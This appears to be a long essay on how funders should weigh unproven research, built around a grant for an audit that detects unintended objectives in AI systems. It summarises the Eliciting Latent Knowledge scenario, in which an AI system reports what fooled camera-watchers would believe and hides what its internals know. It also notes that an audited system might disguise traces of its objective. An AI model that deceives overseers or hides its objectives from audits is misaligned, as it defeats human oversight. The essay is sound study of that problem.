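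All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, the best model typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. This hardly matters to someone choosing which small experiment to run next, because the ranking of ideas is still useful. It matters more to a funder of unproven methods, because most of the expected value comes from a rare large success.

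None of these studies tests whether models can predict if an advance will happen at all. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does, and it reports much worse results. Its test was built from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, and mixed the real advances with altered versions that had not occurred. When asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date, none of the six models was right more than 52.6 per cent of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57 per cent of the time. But when told what the advance would achieve and asked to choose among four ways of achieving it, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79.2 per cent of the time. A model's convincing account of how an audit might work is therefore little reason for the foundation to expect the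 audit to succeed.

Wu and colleagues found that human volunteers were right 73 per cent of the time about whether AI advances in a sample of 100 would happen. GPT-4o, an old model and the only one the volunteers were compared with, scored 52.5 per cent. Many of the advances had been published before the volunteers answered, and although they were told to skip any they recognised, some may have partly remembered the news.

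The models also predicted dates that were too late, by a median of between four months and more than two years. Part of that error comes from how the test was made. Its date questions cover only advances that have already happened, not those still years away, so even a sensible forecaster would look too pessimistic.

Knowing which forecasts to trust can be as useful as making better ones, and human experts were clearly better at this than models in one study. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked both to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts were right about 20 per cent of the time, and the models between 14 and 26 per cent. The experts also rated how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on results they thought unpredictable to about 80 per cent on those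 they thought predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent regardless of their stated confidence. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at this. Until someone shows that they are, a funder should ask human experts both for a forecast and for how predictable they think the result is.

### Forecasts of AI progress

The foundation's audit also has to be ready before developers need it, so the foundation must forecast AI progress as well as its own project. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record on other questions. Its paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that recent results on AI benchmarks suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute's *Experts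 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected about nine months earlier.

This evidence does not justify adding a correction to every expert forecast. Benchmarks respond quickly to better models, but other things the panel predicts, such as effects on the economy, may not. Forecasts made in the same year also tend to be wrong together, so if a year of unexpectedly fast progress makes fifty forecasts too low, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

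The finding still matters for the audit because it suggests that the deadline may be earlier than the advisers assume. Faster AI could speed up the research too, but the foundation can't count on the two effects cancelling out. It should check whether the grant would still be worthwhile if the audit had, say, one year instead of three.

### Making a forecast usable

A single figure such as "5 per cent" combines several judgements. The foundation can ask separately for the chance that the audit is feasible to the stated standard, the chance that the team finishes it in time if it is feasible, and the chance that developers adopt it if it is ready. Multiplying these gives the chance that the grant produces the benefit. The foundation can ask researchers to judge feasibility, use the model of unknown difficulty to help estimate timing, and ask developers what they would use.

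Each later probability must assume that the earlier steps succeeded. An adviser who gives a low chance that the audit will be ready in time because they think it is probably impossible has counted the same doubt twice. Splitting the forecast into too many steps can also make it too low. Ten steps with a 90 per cent chance each give 35 per cent overall, but the real chance is higher if the team could find a way round a failed step.

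Each estimate should be a range, and past overconfidence is a reason to make it wider than feels natural. Suppose the advisers give the ranges below, with middle estimates of 35, 30 and 45 per cent. The middle estimates multiply to 4.7 per cent, just above the 4 per cent the grant needs. The table shows what happens when one estimate moves to either end of its range and the others stay in the middle:

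| Step | Range | Overall chance at the low end | Overall chance at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audit is feasible | 25–50% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| The team finishes in time, if it is feasible | 20–40% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Developers adopt it, if it is ready | 40–50% | 4.2% | 5.3% |

Uncertainty about adoption never changes the decision by itself, so the foundation needn't spend more time on it. Feasibility or timing alone can lower the overall chance to below 4 per cent, so better evidence about either could be worth paying for.

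The foundation can also estimate how much to pay for a forecast. Suppose the true overall chance is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 7.4 per cent, which average 4.7 per cent. Funding the audit without knowing which has an expected value of 4.7 per cent of $200 million, or $9.4 million. If the foundation could find out first, it would choose the $8 million alternative at 2 per cent and the audit, worth $14.8 million, at 7.4 per cent. Those values average $11.4 million, so a perfect forecast would be worth the $2 million difference. Real forecasts are worth less, and another round of ordinary peer review might be worth almost nothing.

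A funder that records its forecasts can eventually check them, but small probabilities take a long time to test. If a foundation makes 100 grants and gives each a 5 per cent chance of success, three successes would be unsurprising whether the true chance was 5 per cent or 3 per cent. The foundation can check intermediate steps sooner, seeing within a year or two whether its teams reach milestones they gave themselves an 80 per cent chance of reaching. If they keep missing them, it can widen its forecast ranges.

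## Must a problem be shown to be solvable before work on it begins?

The foundation's advisers estimate a 25 to 50 per cent chance that the audit is feasible. A cautious board might therefore tell the researchers to prove that such an audit is possible before applying for money to build it.

Yampolskiy makes a similar demand of AI safety research in general. Computer scientists, he writes, normally show that a problem does not belong to a class of unsolvable problems before they invest in solving it. He objects that AI safety researchers instead assume highly capable AI can be controlled, although to his knowledge nobody has published a rigorous argument that this is possible even in principle.

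He also quotes Yudkowsky, who takes the opposite view. Yudkowsky was answering people who called "Friendly AI" impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its own code to remove any constraint. He points out that calling it impossible is a claim about every approach that anyone has thought of or ever will think of. He thinks people should study a problem in the best available technical detail before they call it impossible, especially if a lot depends on the answer.

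The two views are partly compatible. Yampolskiy agrees that people should study the problem closely first, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that a solution exists just because nobody has ruled one out. But a funder who followed Yampolskiy would wait for evidence that a solution exists, while one who followed Yudkowsky would let the research go ahead until someone showed that none exists.

### Proving that a solution exists

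Researchers usually have to solve a problem to prove that it is solvable, so a funder who requires that proof first is asking them to finish the work before it is funded.

Computer scientists often work on problems before anyone knows whether they can be solved. For decades nobody knew whether an algorithm could always tell if a number is prime, and stay reasonably fast as the numbers got longer, without relying on chance or an unproven conjecture. In the 1970s researchers found fast tests that were right with overwhelming probability, and another that worked if an extension of the Riemann hypothesis was true. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found an algorithm that met every condition, which gave the first proof that one existed. A funder who required that proof in 1975 would not have funded any of this work.

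Occasionally someone can prove that a solution exists without finding it. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon proved that codes exist that can send messages over a noisy line with as few errors as anyone wants, provided the sending rate stays below a limit he calculated. He showed that the average error rate of codes chosen at random could be made tiny, so at least one code had to be that good. His proof gave engineers no practical code, and they came close to his limit only in the 1990s, but they knew all along how much improvement was possible. Nobody has a comparable theory of audits for unintended objectives.

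Yudkowsky hints at an existence proof of his own when he says that humans are minds too, and that some of them are nice. This is a good reply to the claim that no mind could be friendly, but it does not show that anyone could build such a mind on purpose, or that it would stay friendly if it became far more powerful than a person.

### Checking for known barriers

Checking whether someone has already proved a problem unsolvable takes much less work than showing that it can be solved. For example, an inventor might propose a program that shortens every computer file without losing any information. There are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so the program would have to turn two different files into the same short file, and nobody could recover both. A reviewer who knows this argument can reject the proposal in minutes.

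Funders can also turn down work on a problem that nobody has proved unsolvable. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris stopped examining submissions on perpetual motion machines and on three ancient geometry problems, including squaring the circle and dividing any angle into three equal parts. Pierre Wantzel did not prove the angle problem unsolvable with ruler and compasses until 1837, and Ferdinand von Lindemann did not prove the same of squaring the circle until 1882. The Academy stopped because it had seen so many bad submissions that it concluded more were not worth its members' time.

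A feasibility review can lose as much as it saves, because reviewers sometimes see barriers that aren't there. Suppose a $50,000 review of the audit proposal has a 10 per cent chance of finding a real barrier. It would save an expected $300,000 of the $3 million grant, or $250,000 after the cost of the review. But if the project has a 5 per cent chance of a $200 million success, and the reviewer wrongly rejects one in 40 of the projects that would have succeeded, the expected loss is also about $250,000.

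Even experts can think a proof rules out more than it does. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published an argument that many physicists took as proof that quantum mechanics could not rest on "hidden variables", unobserved properties that fix the result of every measurement. But one of his premises was a condition that a hidden-variable theory does not have to meet. The philosopher Grete Hermann pointed this out in 1935, to little effect, and in 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory. Reviewers who reject a proposal as impossible should therefore name the theorem and its premises, so that the applicants can check whether the theorem applies to their method.

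On the same figures, if the review finds no barrier, the probability that the audit is feasible rises only from 35 per cent to about 39 per cent. So Yampolskiy is right that researchers should look for known barriers early, but finding none is far from the proof of solvability that he says is missing.

### What Hilbert's conviction led to

In *Mathematical Problems*, a lecture given in Paris, the German mathematician David Hilbert (1900) set out problems for the coming century. He said he was convinced that mathematicians could settle every definite problem, either by answering it or by proving that no solution is possible. He admitted that nobody had proved this, but called the conviction "a powerful incentive to the worker".

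One of David Hilbert's problems was to prove that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. In the 1920s he expanded this into a programme to secure all of mathematics by simple, finite methods. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems about consistent formal systems that include basic arithmetic and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list. Such a system contains arithmetical statements that it can neither prove nor disprove, and it cannot prove its own consistency. According to the encyclopedia article *Hilbert's problems*, Hilbert lived for another 12 years but does not seem to have written a formal response to the theorems.

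In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann also asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given statement of basic logic is valid. To prove that no such procedure exists, someone first had to define "procedure" precisely enough to reason about all of them at once. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each did this in the 1930s. Turing's definition used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and this machine became the standard theoretical model of a computer.

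Hilbert's tenth problem was to devise a process that would determine, in a finite number of steps, whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. For instance, x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2, while 3x + 6y = 1 has none, because the left side is always a multiple of 3. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no such process exists.

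Matiyasevich's result showed that the process Hilbert asked for cannot exist. *Hilbert's problems* describes this as contradicting Hilbert's philosophy of mathematics, but his conviction allowed for proofs of impossibility, so in that sense Matiyasevich settled the problem. Gödel's first theorem is harder to reconcile with the conviction, because it means that no single system of this kind can settle every arithmetical question. But a statement that one system leaves open may be provable in a stronger one, so the theorem doesn't identify any problem that mathematicians can never settle.

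Hilbert's assumption that his problems could be solved was useful even though some of the solutions he wanted did not exist. This was partly because he stated precisely what a solution would have to do, and because mathematicians valued a proof of impossibility as a major result. The amateurs who tried for centuries to square the circle also assumed that there was a solution, and most of them left nothing of value. A funder cannot judge from one famous success how often such an assumption leads to useful results.

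### What an impossibility proof leaves open

The modern form of Turing's argument shows how a proof can rule out methods that nobody has thought of yet. If a program H could determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop, someone could use H to write another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D then runs for ever if H's output is "yes" and stops if it is "no". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D. This contradicts the assumption that H works for every program, so H cannot exist, however it is written.

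Many later proofs build on Turing's by reduction. Matiyasevich's result means that, for any program and input, one can write an equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program stops on that input. A general method for deciding whether such equations have whole-number solutions could therefore also be used to decide which programs stop, which Turing had proved impossible.

Each proof applies to a particular task, a particular class of methods and a particular set of premises. If any of these changes, the task may become possible. For Turing's problem, some of the possibilities are:

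| What changes | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Restricted cases: every loop in the program repeats a fixed number of times | The program always stops |
| Incomplete answers: the checker may answer "don't know" | Existing tools can show that many practical programs stop |
| Extra information: the programmer supplies a proof that the program stops | A checker can verify the proof |
| Changed premises: the computer has a fixed amount of memory and receives no new input | A checker can watch for a repeated state, though there are usually too many states for this to be practical |

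For other problems, an approximate answer may be good enough. Most computer scientists doubt that any fast method can always find the shortest round trip through a large set of cities. But if a direct journey is never longer than a detour, a method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 quickly finds a trip at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest.

The value of the easier version depends on its use. A checker that often answers "don't know" can still save programmers a lot of time, but it offers little protection against someone who deliberately writes programs it can't judge. If the foundation's audit worked only on systems that did not hide anything, developers could not rely on it for the systems that worry them most.

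Yampolskiy mainly considers the hardest form of the control problem, in which a superintelligent AI keeps improving itself. He reasons that anyone who solved that could also handle the simpler forms. This is a sensible way to look for a complete solution, but proving that nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence would not show that nobody can control a weaker system. Yampolskiy accepts this, noting that programmers can fully verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, and he leaves the easier cases to future work.

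### Asking how and asking whether

Peirce, whose economy of research ranks questions by the return on studying them, had a more modest view than Hilbert of what inquirers must assume. Klemick, in *Of Hopes and Hinges*, argues that Peirce thought an inquirer must act as if the question has an answer that inquiry could reach, but need only hope that it does. Believing that every question has such an answer would be unreasonable, since probably nobody will ever find out how many times Winston Churchill sneezed in 1945. According to Klemick, beliefs must be justified by evidence, whereas hopes are justified mainly by practical reasons, so a hope can be a good guide to action even when the corresponding belief would be unjustified.

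Klemick rejects Andrew Howat's interpretation, which treats Peirce's link between truth and inquiry as a "hinge", a commitment so basic that nobody can support it or seriously doubt it. A hope suits a funder better than a hinge, because people can give up a hope when pursuing it becomes too expensive. Peirce's hope is also quite limited, since a researcher can hope to find out whether the audit is possible without hoping that it is.

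In *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*, Willard-Kyle argues that people should inquire into a question only if they know that it has a true answer. This would explain what is wrong with asking why the sun sets in the east, and why it sounds odd to say "I don't know whether there is a party, but when is the party?" By this norm, someone who has no idea how big the inner planets are should not ask whether Earth or Mars is the largest of them. The question has a true answer, Earth, but the person asking doesn't know that, because for all they know the largest is Venus.

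Falbo, in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, finds this requirement too strict. In one of her examples, a tourist asks a stranger where the local coffee shop is and learns that the town has banned coffee. The question had no true answer, but it was reasonable to ask, and asking it corrected the tourist's false belief. Falbo makes the same point about Johann Joachim Becher, who proposed an early form of the theory that burning releases a substance, later called phlogiston. No such substance exists, but she denies that Becher was wrong to ask why burning released it.

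Falbo proposes a weaker norm, which forbids inquiry into a question when it is rational to be sure that the inquiry will leave you no better informed about it. In one of her examples, a baker spends hours trying to find the exact weight of the first loaf of bread ever made, although he knows that no record survives. Falbo's norm still rules this out, while Willard-Kyle's does not, because the loaf certainly had a weight.

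Willard-Kyle concedes that questions without true answers can lead to good inquiry, but compares them to mistakes, which people can learn from and should still try to avoid. He also uses "inquire" narrowly, to mean wondering about a question, so his norm does not directly apply to grants. Falbo says her norm leaves room for practical reasons not to inquire. Almost any research project could teach somebody something, so a funder who relied on her norm alone would rarely turn one down.

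Rosa, in *Rules for the Inquiring Mind*, takes a middle position. He rejects Willard-Kyle's norm but holds that people should not inquire into a question if they cannot possibly know the answer. But nobody can tell in advance whether this rule forbids research on an unproven method.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by asking whether something can be done instead of how to do it. "How can an auditor detect any unintended objective?" presupposes that there is a way. Asking "Can an auditor detect any unintended objective?" avoids that presupposition, and once the foundation has specified the standard and the access, the true answer must be yes or no. This question therefore satisfies Willard-Kyle's norm even if the audit is impossible. Yampolskiy doubts that the control problem has a solution, but he defines it by asking how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from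 a superior intelligence, which presupposes that there is one.

Falbo considers this way out and thinks it makes little difference, because the tourist would have learned just as much by asking where the coffee shop was as by asking whether there was one. That is true when a stranger can correct the mistake at once. In research, a false presupposition can go uncorrected for years, because each failed attempt might only mean that the team should try another approach.

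Researchers often investigate whether something is possible by trying to do it, so both questions may lead to the same experiments at first. But a team answering the "can" question also has a reason to look for an impossibility proof, and can count one as a success. For example, the P versus NP problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and the Clay Mathematics Institute will consider awarding its $1 million prize for a proof in either direction. The foundation could similarly ask its researchers for either a working audit or an argument that no audit with the stated access can meet the standard.

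### Believing and assuming

A team that is asking whether the audit is possible may still spend most days working as if it is. The philosopher and psychologist William James thought people were sometimes entitled to go further and believe something without evidence. Klein (2015) explains in *Science, Religion, and “The Will to Believe”* that James allowed this only when the choice was important and unavoidable, the person could sincerely accept either option, and they had to choose before they could get evidence. James had noticed that scientists must adopt hypotheses before they can test them.

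Choosing whether to fund the audit may meet several of these conditions, since a foundation that keeps putting off the decision has in effect declined. But the foundation can fund the research without believing that the audit is possible, and even while expecting it to fail, for example if it gives the audit a 5 per cent chance of success. James made this harder to see by treating belief as a settled readiness to act, which makes it hard to distinguish believing something from consistently acting on it.

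Later philosophers distinguished belief from acceptance. L. J. Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) defines belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. People can choose what to accept, but normally not what to believe. A researcher can therefore accept "an audit exists" as a premise when designing experiments without feeling any more confident that it is true.

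Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, adds that practical pressures may make it reasonable to accept something in one context but not in another, even when the evidence is the same. He also distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and from pretence. A researcher who assumes that an audit exists is not pretending, because the assumption determines which experiments the team runs.

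This supports the separation that Anderson and Peters recommended for carbon removal. Researchers can assume in the laboratory that a method exists, while a developer deciding which precautions to keep assumes that it will never become available. They can reasonably use different assumptions because they are making different decisions, and a wrong assumption would do much more harm in the decision about precautions.

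Accepting an assumption may not be completely separate from believing it. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* argues that acceptance, though distinct from belief, rests on it. Someone who was certain that no audit could exist would probably find it hard to spend three years designing one. A working assumption can also affect how people search and how confident they become. The foundation can at least ask applicants separately what they will assume in their work and how likely they think it is to be true. Only their estimate of that likelihood belongs in the calculation of expected value.

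## How does assuming a solution exists change the search?

People who expect a problem to have a solution search longer before they give up. Payne and Duggan (2011), in *Giving up problem solving*, tested this in three experiments with water-jar problems, in which the solver must measure a given amount of water using only jars of known sizes. Some of these problems are impossible to solve. For example, a 4-litre jar and a 6-litre jar cannot be used to measure 5 litres, because filling, emptying and pouring always leave an even number of litres in each jar.

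Payne and Duggan gave people unsolvable water-jar problems after telling them truthfully how likely a problem was to be solvable. The higher that probability, the longer people kept trying. They also kept trying longer when a problem had more possible combinations of water levels, since there was more to search. According to *Initial judgment of solvability* (2023), people who had been told that more of the problems were solvable were also less confident when they judged one unsolvable.

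Searching longer when a solution seems more likely is mostly sensible. Suppose a solver has a list of equally likely candidate solutions to check, and gives up once the chance that any of the remaining ones works has fallen to one in three. A solver who starts at 50 per cent gives up after checking half the list, while one who starts at 80 per cent checks seven eighths of it. But if a solver starts at 100 per cent, no number of failed attempts lowers the estimate. In research the list may have no end, so someone who is certain that a method exists never gets a reason to stop.

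A false expectation can also influence people. In *Initial judgment of solvability*, half of the problems were solvable, but the experimenters told some participants that the figure was 33 per cent and others that it was 66 per cent. Participants looked briefly at each problem and judged whether it had a solution. Their answers depended partly on the figure they had heard and partly on superficial features unrelated to solvability, such as whether the shapes in a visual puzzle were easy to name. In an earlier experiment by Lauterman and Ackerman with the same kind of visual puzzle, people spent more time on the puzzles they had first judged solvable, whether or not they were. First impressions did not have this effect on every task, and in the 2023 experiments they did not predict how people later dealt with word puzzles. Still, a funder should be wary of thinking an audit feasible because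 the proposal describes it in familiar terms.

Two findings suggest that the longer people search, the more willing they become to submit a weak answer instead of admitting that they have none. Ackerman (2026), in *It’s Time to Opt Out*, reviews evidence that people lower their standards as they think, and eventually submit answers they would have considered too doubtful at the start. In Ackerman's three experiments, with 596 participants, the level of confidence at which people gave up stayed about the same however long they had been thinking. The tasks took seconds or minutes, and nobody has shown that the same happens over years. But if it does, the foundation's researchers might present an audit in their third year that they would have rejected in their first. Asking how confident they feel would be an unreliable check, since a review by Ackerman and Thompson (2017) found that people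 use confidence to decide how much effort to make even when it is a poor guide to accuracy.

### Staying too long

Testing whether people give up at the right time requires a task with a known best strategy. Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues designed one in *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go* and recruited 3,632 people to try it. Each player had 100 button presses. Every button had a fixed but unknown chance of giving a point. Players could switch to a new button at any time without penalty, but could never return to an old one.

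The best strategy is to keep a button that has never failed and to drop one as soon as its failures equal its successes. Between these extremes, the decision depends on how many presses remain. For example, after three successes and one failure, a player should move on if 39 or more presses remain, because there is still time to find and use a better button. After nine successes and eight failures, the player should move on even with only two presses left.

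People broadly followed the strategy. They almost always kept buttons that had never failed, and most tried a fairly small number before settling on one. But they kept poor buttons too long. When a button had failed two more times than it had succeeded, players kept it about half the time, although they should already have dropped it. They abandoned 96.6 per cent of such buttons before the gap reached five. These figures probably understate the problem slightly, because Sukhov and colleagues excluded 242 participants, including everyone who had kept a button until it had failed at least 20 more times than it had succeeded.

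Players could switch buttons for free, so something else must explain why they stayed. Sukhov and colleagues suggest that players may have been optimistic, reluctant to abandon past effort, or inattentive to what other buttons might offer, but did not test these explanations.

Students in *Conditions under which college students cease learning* (2023) kept trying even when they could make no progress. They had to work out which feature of a pair of abstract figures identified the correct choice. In one problem no feature did, and the computer marked about half the answers correct at random. The students knew they could quit, but in the first experiment 69 per cent of the 67 students continued to the limit of 64 attempts. They had little reason to stop, since the instructions asked for as many correct answers in a row as possible and quitting earned them nothing. The random successes may also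 have looked like progress, much as a few lucky results can encourage a research team.

None of this proves that researchers persist for too long, because research differs from the button game. The game gives a clear result after every press, and pressing a button doesn't improve it, whereas a failed experiment can help a team design the next one. A laboratory can also return to a method it has abandoned. Most importantly, every success in the game is worth one point, while a single success in research can make up for many failures. If researchers dropped a method as soon as its failures equalled its successes, they would abandon almost every unproven method after the first failed experiment, including those worth funding.

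The game also leaves out the embarrassment of having backed the wrong project. Barry Staw studied this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) by asking 240 business students to play a company's finance chief. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development, and others learned that a predecessor had made the choice. All of them then saw how the chosen division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had chosen a division that went on to do badly gave it about $13 million. The other groups gave the originally chosen division only about $8 million to $9 million. One of those groups had seen a predecessor's choice do just as badly, so failure alone does not explain the extra money.

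Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. Sleesman and colleagues pooled later studies in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012) and found that people tend to commit more when they are responsible for the original decision and when they have already spent more. It also happens outside the laboratory. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007) surveyed independent inventors whom an evaluation service had advised to quit, based on criteria that had predicted failure well. About a third kept spending money on their inventions, and more than half kept spending time on them.

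### Giving up too early

People can also stop too soon. Across the seven studies in *People underestimate the value of persistence for creative performance* (2015), Lucas and Nordgren found that people working on creative tasks consistently underestimated how productive they would be if they continued. The work felt difficult, and people took the difficulty as a sign that they were running out of ideas. In one study, this made them less willing to pay for a chance to continue, so they earned less.

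These results seem to contradict the evidence on escalation, but the tasks differ. People thinking of ideas for an advertisement can nearly always produce another if they persist, even when it feels hopeless, whereas people looking for a pattern in random feedback gain nothing by persisting, however promising it feels. Work on an unproven method could resemble either task, and the researchers may not know which.

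So the foundation can look at who wants to stop or continue a project and why, but it can't correct for human nature by always stopping a little earlier or later. If the person who chose the project wants to continue because it has already cost $2 million, the escalation experiments are a reason to be suspicious. Lucas and Nordgren's results are a reason to hesitate when a team wants to stop because the work has become difficult, while it is still producing ideas that differ from its earlier ones.

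### Kuhn's puzzles

Whole research communities can share the assumption that a solution exists. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that most scientists work within a paradigm, an accepted body of theory and model solutions that guides further research. He called this work "normal science" and compared it to solving puzzles. A jigsaw puzzle is made to have a solution, and a paradigm similarly helps the scientists who accept it choose problems they can assume are solvable.

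Assuming a solution exists encourages scientists to do long, detailed work that they might otherwise think too risky. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's theory of gravity could explain the discrepancy. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position.

Le Verrier later made the same assumption about Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from predictions. In 1859 he proposed that unseen matter, perhaps another planet, lay closer to the Sun. Astronomers spent decades searching for this planet, which they named Vulcan. Several reported seeing it, but it does not exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. The orbit did have an explanation, but the astronomers had assumed the wrong kind, and Le Verrier's success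 with Neptune made that mistake more tempting.

Kuhn described why a mistaken assumption that a solution exists can last. During normal science, people blame a failure on the scientist rather than the theory. If ten teams fail to solve a problem, each failure can look like a lack of skill, so nobody treats the failures together as evidence that the problem has no solution of the expected kind.

The assumption also influences which problems scientists choose. Kuhn wrote that urgent problems such as curing cancer or designing a lasting peace are often not puzzles, largely because they may have no solution. A community that prefers puzzles may therefore neglect important problems that might not be solvable. That gives a funder an opportunity, because money makes more difference where few others will work. But the foundation's researchers have no established theory showing that an audit for unintended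 objectives is possible. If they treat it as a puzzle, they assume a solution exists without the grounds that scientists doing normal science usually have.

### Proposing a method and trying to break it

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the objectives their developers intend. He assumes that a solution exists while he proposes a method, then tries to show that the method does not work. *My research methodology* (2021) describes how he looks for a plausible story in which the method fails badly. If he finds one, he changes the method or starts again.

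In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu applied the procedure to a problem close to the foundation's. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras. The owners would see nothing wrong, even though the system's internal workings might contain information that the diamond was gone. The problem was how to train the system to report that information.

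One person plays the builder and suggests training the system on questions the owners can answer themselves. Another plays the breaker and looks for a case where this fails. Training might produce a system that reports what is in the vault, but it might equally produce one that reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both give the same answers on every training question, so the training can't separate them, and they differ only when the cameras mislead people. The builder must then suggest something that would favour the first system.

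The procedure is cheap because the breaker needs only an argument to eliminate an idea. Suppose a team has 20 ideas, each of which would cost $150,000 to build and test. Testing them all would use the foundation's whole $3 million. If the team first spends $5,000 arguing about each idea and eliminates 15, the total cost, including tests of the other five, is $850,000.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes, but nobody solved the problem. A long run of broken proposals can still be more useful than ordinary failures, because the people who break them record why each one failed. If many fail for the same reason, someone may be able to turn that reason into an impossibility proof, or at least identify the condition that a successful method would have to meet.

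The breaker may miss the case that defeats a proposal, so a proposal's survival is weak evidence that it will work in practice. The breaker may also reject a useful method because of a case that would rarely or never arise. Christiano accepts that second risk because he wants methods that work even in the worst case. The foundation might not, if an audit that catches most unintended objectives would be enough for it.

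### One convenient assumption leads to another

In 2022 Yudkowsky, who by then thought humanity very unlikely to survive advanced AI, warned against acting as if a doubtful plan will work on the grounds that everyone is doomed if it fails, so only the case in which it succeeds matters. He objected that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Each time they meet another unwelcome fact, they reason that they would be doomed if it were true, and so assume it is false. They soon have a plan for a world that is very unlikely to be the real one, usually without having kept count of their assumptions.

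The foundation's researchers could easily accumulate assumptions, because each one seems modest, especially to someone who has already accepted the others. They might assume that a system's objective leaves a readable trace in its activations, that a method tested on small systems will work on large ones, that the system will not disguise the trace, and that developers will give auditors full access. If these assumptions are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 6 per cent. A fifth independent assumption with the same odds would reduce it to about 3 per cent.

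Yudkowsky added that bad plans take people and money away from better ones. He expected any good luck to help mainly those who had stayed realistic, since they would be ready to use it. Many people dispute his forecast of doom, but the warning about accumulating assumptions doesn't depend on it.

His alternative was to keep trying to improve the odds of survival while being honest about how poor they are, an attitude he called dying with dignity. He measured progress by the logarithm of those odds, so raising them from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 counts as much as raising them from 1:1 to 2:1. This may help people work hard without having to believe they will succeed, but a funder should not use it to compare grants. The first improvement adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival and the second about 17, so the second has far more expected value.

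In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish objected that Yudkowsky's phrase was depressing and would not help him do his best work. In card games, an "out" is a card that could still win a losing hand, and a player who plays to an out prepares for that card to come. This can be the right strategy even when the card is unlikely, because if the player would lose with any other card, the choice only matters if the out comes.

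Research seldom meets that condition completely. If the audit is impossible, which design the team tests first matters little, so the team can choose among designs as if one of them will work. But the size of the budget then matters a great deal, because the money could have been spent on something else. An experiment that would reveal the impossibility early is also valuable, and a team that plans only for success will tend to leave it out.

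People who doubt that a solution will come can consider entirely different work. In 2024, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. Assuming that the research would succeed would have made that choice harder to consider.

### Keeping the search honest

A funder can ask applicants to list what must be true for their method to work, give each item a probability, and describe a result that would change their minds. The list makes it harder to add assumptions unnoticed. If the estimates are no lower after two years of failure, the funder should ask whether the experiments could not have revealed much or the team is ignoring the results.

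A funder can also pay other people to attack the most doubtful assumption. They should earn as much for a sound refutation as the original team would for progress. Someone from neither group should judge whether the refutation is realistic, because the attackers have a reason to invent far-fetched cases and the original team may dismiss every case as far-fetched. If experts are scarce, members of the original team can take turns attacking the assumption, although they may be gentler with their own ideas.

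Published failures prevent repeated work. They can also show whether ten teams failed for unrelated reasons or were stopped by the same obstacle, so each report should state which assumption failed. Readers who know only that ten teams failed may blame the teams, as Kuhn expected.

Review dates are useful because people do not reliably stop on their own. In *Conditions under which college students cease learning*, most students who were told to continue only until they felt confident of the answer still used every attempt on an unsolvable task. They quit more often only when the experimenters changed the time demands or gave them fewer chances of reward. Setting a date when funding ends unless somebody renews it is therefore likely to work better than asking the team to reflect on its progress. The calculation of when to stop determines how far apart the dates should be and how much to spend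 between them.

Staw's experiment is a reason to have someone who did not approve the original grant decide whether to renew it. That person should use a standard set before the work began, in case the team has lowered its own. They should also compare the team's output with its forecast, because work that feels hopeless may still be productive. If the researchers expected to test two new designs in a year but tested four, and each failed for a different reason, their discouragement alone is a poor reason to stop.

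## How should money be spread over uncertain methods, and when should it stop?

A funder willing to stop at a review date can afford to start riskier projects. Suppose the first step of a project costs $10 million and has a 20 per cent chance of revealing a method that will return $500 million after another $100 million of work. If the first step reveals no such method, the later work would achieve nothing.

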